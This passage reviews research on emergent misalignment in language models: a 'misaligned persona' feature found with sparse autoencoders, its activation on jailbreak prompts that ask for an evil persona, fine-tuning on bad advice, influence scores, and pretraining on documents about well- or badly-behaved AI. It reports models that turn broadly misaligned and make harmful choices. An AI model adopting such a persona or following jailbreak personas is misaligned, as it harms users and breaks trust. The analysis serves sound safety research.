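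The researchers also tested the latent on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. It was especially active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt an unscrupulous persona. A randomly chosen jailbreak of this kind activates the latent more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time. This is better evidence of what the latent responds to than a few top examples.

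OpenAI's summary states that the model "learned this pattern from training on data that describes bad behavior". Its conclusion says more cautiously that the model can represent such personas "presumably as a result of training on diverse internet text". In the paper, Wang and colleagues say only that the model "may learn" misaligned personas during pretraining. They didn't pretrain a model on different data or calculate influence scores for pretraining documents. The web documents they read came from WebText, an open dataset that differs from the one used to train the SAE, so those documents may not have been in the SAE's training data.

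The paper's results do make it likely that the feature formed before fine-tuning. The SAE learned the latent from the base model's activations, and the latent responds to long passages that have few words in common. SAEs trained on random networks mostly find latents for single tokens, so this latent probably reflects something the model learned. Since the base model had only been pretrained, some of its pretraining data must have been responsible.

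Quotations from villains are a plausible source of the feature, because knowing that a speaker is cruel helps predict what they will say next. But the model could also have learned to track speakers' characters from novels, interviews and forum arguments, most of which involve fairly decent people. It might then need very little additional data to represent cruel speakers. Court reports and articles condemning cruelty could also have contributed. All of these explanations are compatible with the same top-activating examples.

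As with BERT's neurons, the pattern depends on the collection searched. The WebText examples suggest that the source is villains' speech, while the chat examples suggest jailbreaks.

### Similar features in open models

In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) found comparable features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. One Qwen feature responds to fictional villains such as Sauron, and one Llama feature responds to jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona. Setting ten such features to zero in each model substantially reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. The training data for their SAEs included pretraining text, chats and about 0.5% misaligned examples. The SAEs might have learned some of the latents because of these misaligned examples, even if the model already represented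 the properties.

Vetter and colleagues used these SAEs along with existing ones for two Gemma models. They fine-tuned each of the four models on subtly harmful advice and, separately, on good advice from the same domain. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions of each model filters out changes caused by training on the domain itself, such as medical text. They selected 126 features for steering, and 25 of them induced misalignment. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

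To find which documents activate these features, Vetter and colleagues took a million web pages from an open pretraining corpus, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. The companies behind the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so this corpus is a substitute, and nobody knows which of its pages the models saw. For each of 23 features, the researchers ranked the pages by average activation over all tokens, which favours documents that activate the feature throughout over those with a single strong peak.

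Many of the top pages were about villains, domination and coercive control. They included character descriptions from fan sites, but also first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who described harming people as self-defence. The sarcasm features responded more to style than to subject. For some features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top 1,000 pages, compared with about 4% each if the pages were spread evenly over 24 topics.

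Vetter and colleagues write in their conclusion that data attribution "traces" the features to these documents. They are more accurate in their limitations section, where they write that the method doesn't establish that the documents helped the models learn the features. The ranking measures activation, so it has the same limitations as any other list of top-activating examples.

### Fine-tuning on the documents

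Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 pages that most activated one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. If each feature had been equally likely to become more or less active, the probability of at least 21 increases would be about 3 in 100,000. But training an assistant to answer with raw web pages makes it behave less like an assistant, and that alone might strengthen features for other personas. The researchers also fine-tuned models on random pages, but they used those models to compare rates of misalignment, not changes in the features' activations.

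They next tested whether such pages cause emergent misalignment. For three of the features, they had a language model write a user prompt to go with each page and score the results for quality and misaligned content. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs and prepared two versions. In one, another model removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the page only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate:

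| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Human-written pages that activate the persona feature | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random human-written pages | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic answers based on the activating pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic answers based on random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent, while the synthetic answers caused more misalignment and left it fairly coherent. Synthetic pairs based on pages that activate Gemma 3's feature also misaligned Gemma 2, with a misalignment rate of up to 10.8%.

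Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on human-written data such as vulnerable code from public repositories and bad answers to maths problems. When they excluded models that had become too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the persona latent was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human answers, training on the rewritten versions caused less incoherence and less misalignment. Neither study shows whether human-written text causes so little misalignment because of its style, its format or something else about it.

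Vetter and colleagues compared synthetic pairs based on activating pages with pairs based on random pages, using two models and two learning rates. The pairs based on activating pages caused more misalignment in all four comparisons, with a combined rate of 5.2% versus 2.3%. They warn that each comparison used few fine-tuning runs and only eight questions, so the statistical test probably overstates the certainty. A more basic problem is that the activating pages had been selected for misaligned content and the random pages had not. The difference could therefore come from this selection rather than from ranking pages by activation. Random pages that had passed the same selection would be a better control.

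These experiments don't settle where the features came from. Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has the feature, so success would show only that the pages can strengthen it. Failure wouldn't rule the pages out, because a page may have helped form the feature during pretraining even if it makes poor training data for an assistant later. The synthetic answers raised the activation of Gemma 3's persona feature and caused more misalignment than the original pages, but the feature can't have come from those answers because the researchers created them after Gemma 3 had finished training.

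Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant role, with synthetic data acting as an efficient pointer to that persona. This would explain why a small amount of data has such broad effects. It would also mean that the data that make a model misaligned could be almost entirely different from the data that taught it the persona.

### Which bad advice has the most effect

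Influence scores can help identify which fine-tuning examples cause misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, and repeated the experiment with education and cars. To measure misalignment, they sampled ten of the fine-tuned model's answers to each of 44 prompts and had another model score them. They then calculated a gradient that contrasts the more misaligned answers to a prompt with the less misaligned ones, so that the influence scores wouldn't just reflect the ability to give advice or write English.

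They checked the scores by retraining the model 12 times on each selection of data, varying the starting parameters and data order. After training on all the career advice, about 45% of answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Luo and colleagues found removal by influence unreliable for abstentions and refusals, but they removed only 2.5% of the examples. Removing more examples and retraining 12 times make an effect easier to detect.

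The scores also distinguished among examples in the middle of the ranking. The researchers divided the ranked data into ten equal groups and trained on one group at a time. Training on the most influential group produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random group, and training on the least influential produced a rate about 20 points below. The rate generally fell from the most to the least influential group, though not at every step.

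To find out why some examples of bad advice are more effective than others, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate them on properties such as wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Overconfidence and wrongness correlated moderately with influence. But selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence, and the researchers say they have no convincing explanation for the difference. Part of the explanation may be how well an example teaches the narrow task, since training on the least influential 20% also lowered the rate of bad advice within the domain, from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

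Another experiment mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, separated the two almost perfectly, and more accurately than influence scores did. But filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. How bad a text looks therefore doesn't fully predict its effect, even in a dataset of a few thousand short examples. It may predict the effect less well in a pretraining corpus, where the texts are far more varied.

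The most influential examples also differed between models. For car advice, the rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. So although the persona feature has similar top-activating examples in several models, those models may have learned it from different kinds of data.

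Paulo and colleagues measured misaligned answers rather than the persona feature. One could compute the scores for the feature instead, as Kowal and colleagues did for an "evil" direction, but scores for fine-tuning data would still explain only how the feature became stronger.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data. They suspected that a model trained on many stories and articles about dangerous AI might come to behave like the AI in them. To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text. They trained one model on the ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which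 an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. They had written the synthetic documents to match one set of scenarios but not the other:

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
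| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the model hadn't simply memorised answers, because there was a similar fall on the other scenarios. The rise to 51% is much less convincing, because it didn't extend to the other scenarios. Tice and colleagues did only one training run per dataset, so they don't know how much the results vary by chance. Still, their results are much more direct evidence about pretraining data than a list of activating documents.

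However, they observed an effect on behaviour and didn't look for a persona feature in any of the models. The documents about well-behaved AI could have prevented such a feature from forming, weakened it, or left it intact while teaching the model that AI assistants don't act like that persona. The timing of the documents makes the last possibility quite plausible. Adding them only in the final 1% of training changed the base model's choices more than spreading about ten times as much synthetic text throughout training. Before that final 1%, the model had read roughly 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, so it could probably already represent good and bad characters.

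Training on documents about well-behaved AI also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. This would make sense if the persona feature was still there for fine-tuning to strengthen, though the models could have become misaligned in another way. Even the training data with little about AI would have included plenty of human villains, because the filter targeted general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans.

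Tice and colleagues have released their models and suggest comparing the models' internals. Looking for the persona feature in all four would be a fairly easy next step. It could show whether training text about AI affects the feature, but not whether villains' speech does.

### An experiment on the feature's origin

Vetter and colleagues name the direct test, which is to add or remove the activating documents during pretraining or midtraining, a late stage of training before fine-tuning. Midtraining would cost less, but it can test how a feature formed only if the feature isn't there when midtraining begins. Otherwise it tests what strengthens or preserves the feature. To establish the origin, researchers would have to pretrain several models from the start:

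| Change to the pretraining data | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | Whether the feature forms normally |
| Remove the documents that most activate it | Whether activation identifies its source |
| Remove quotations from immoral characters | Whether it depends on their speech |
| Remove as many other quotations, matched for length and source | Whether any loss of dialogue has the same effect |
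| Remove other descriptions of bad behaviour | Whether it depends on descriptions rather than speech |
| Rewrite the immoral quotations so that the speakers are decent | Whether the content matters, with the amount of dialogue unchanged |

Researchers would have to choose the quotations by content, not by how much they activate the feature, or the third test would largely repeat the second. They would also have to test each change with several random seeds.

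The researchers would train SAEs on every model at several points in its training and look for a latent that activates in the same pattern on a fixed set of new passages. If they found one, they would steer with it to check whether it has the same effect. Finally, they would fine-tune each model on bad advice. If a model without the feature still became broadly misaligned, emergent misalignment wouldn't depend on this feature alone.

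The experiment would take a lot of computation at the scale Tice and colleagues used. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so six datasets with three seeds each would take 360,000 hours. But other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. If computation is proportional to model size, all 18 runs at that size would take about 26,000 hours for the same amount of text. Anyone running the experiment would first need to confirm that such a small model has a comparable persona feature.

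If the feature failed to form without the immoral quotations but still formed without other dialogue, that would be strong evidence that it depends on villains' speech, at least in models of that kind. If it only formed later without the quotations, they would have sped up its formation without being necessary. The feature might also form no matter which documents were removed, as induction heads did when Chen and colleagues blocked their most influential texts. No single kind of document in the experiment would then be its source, even if villains' speech strongly activates it.
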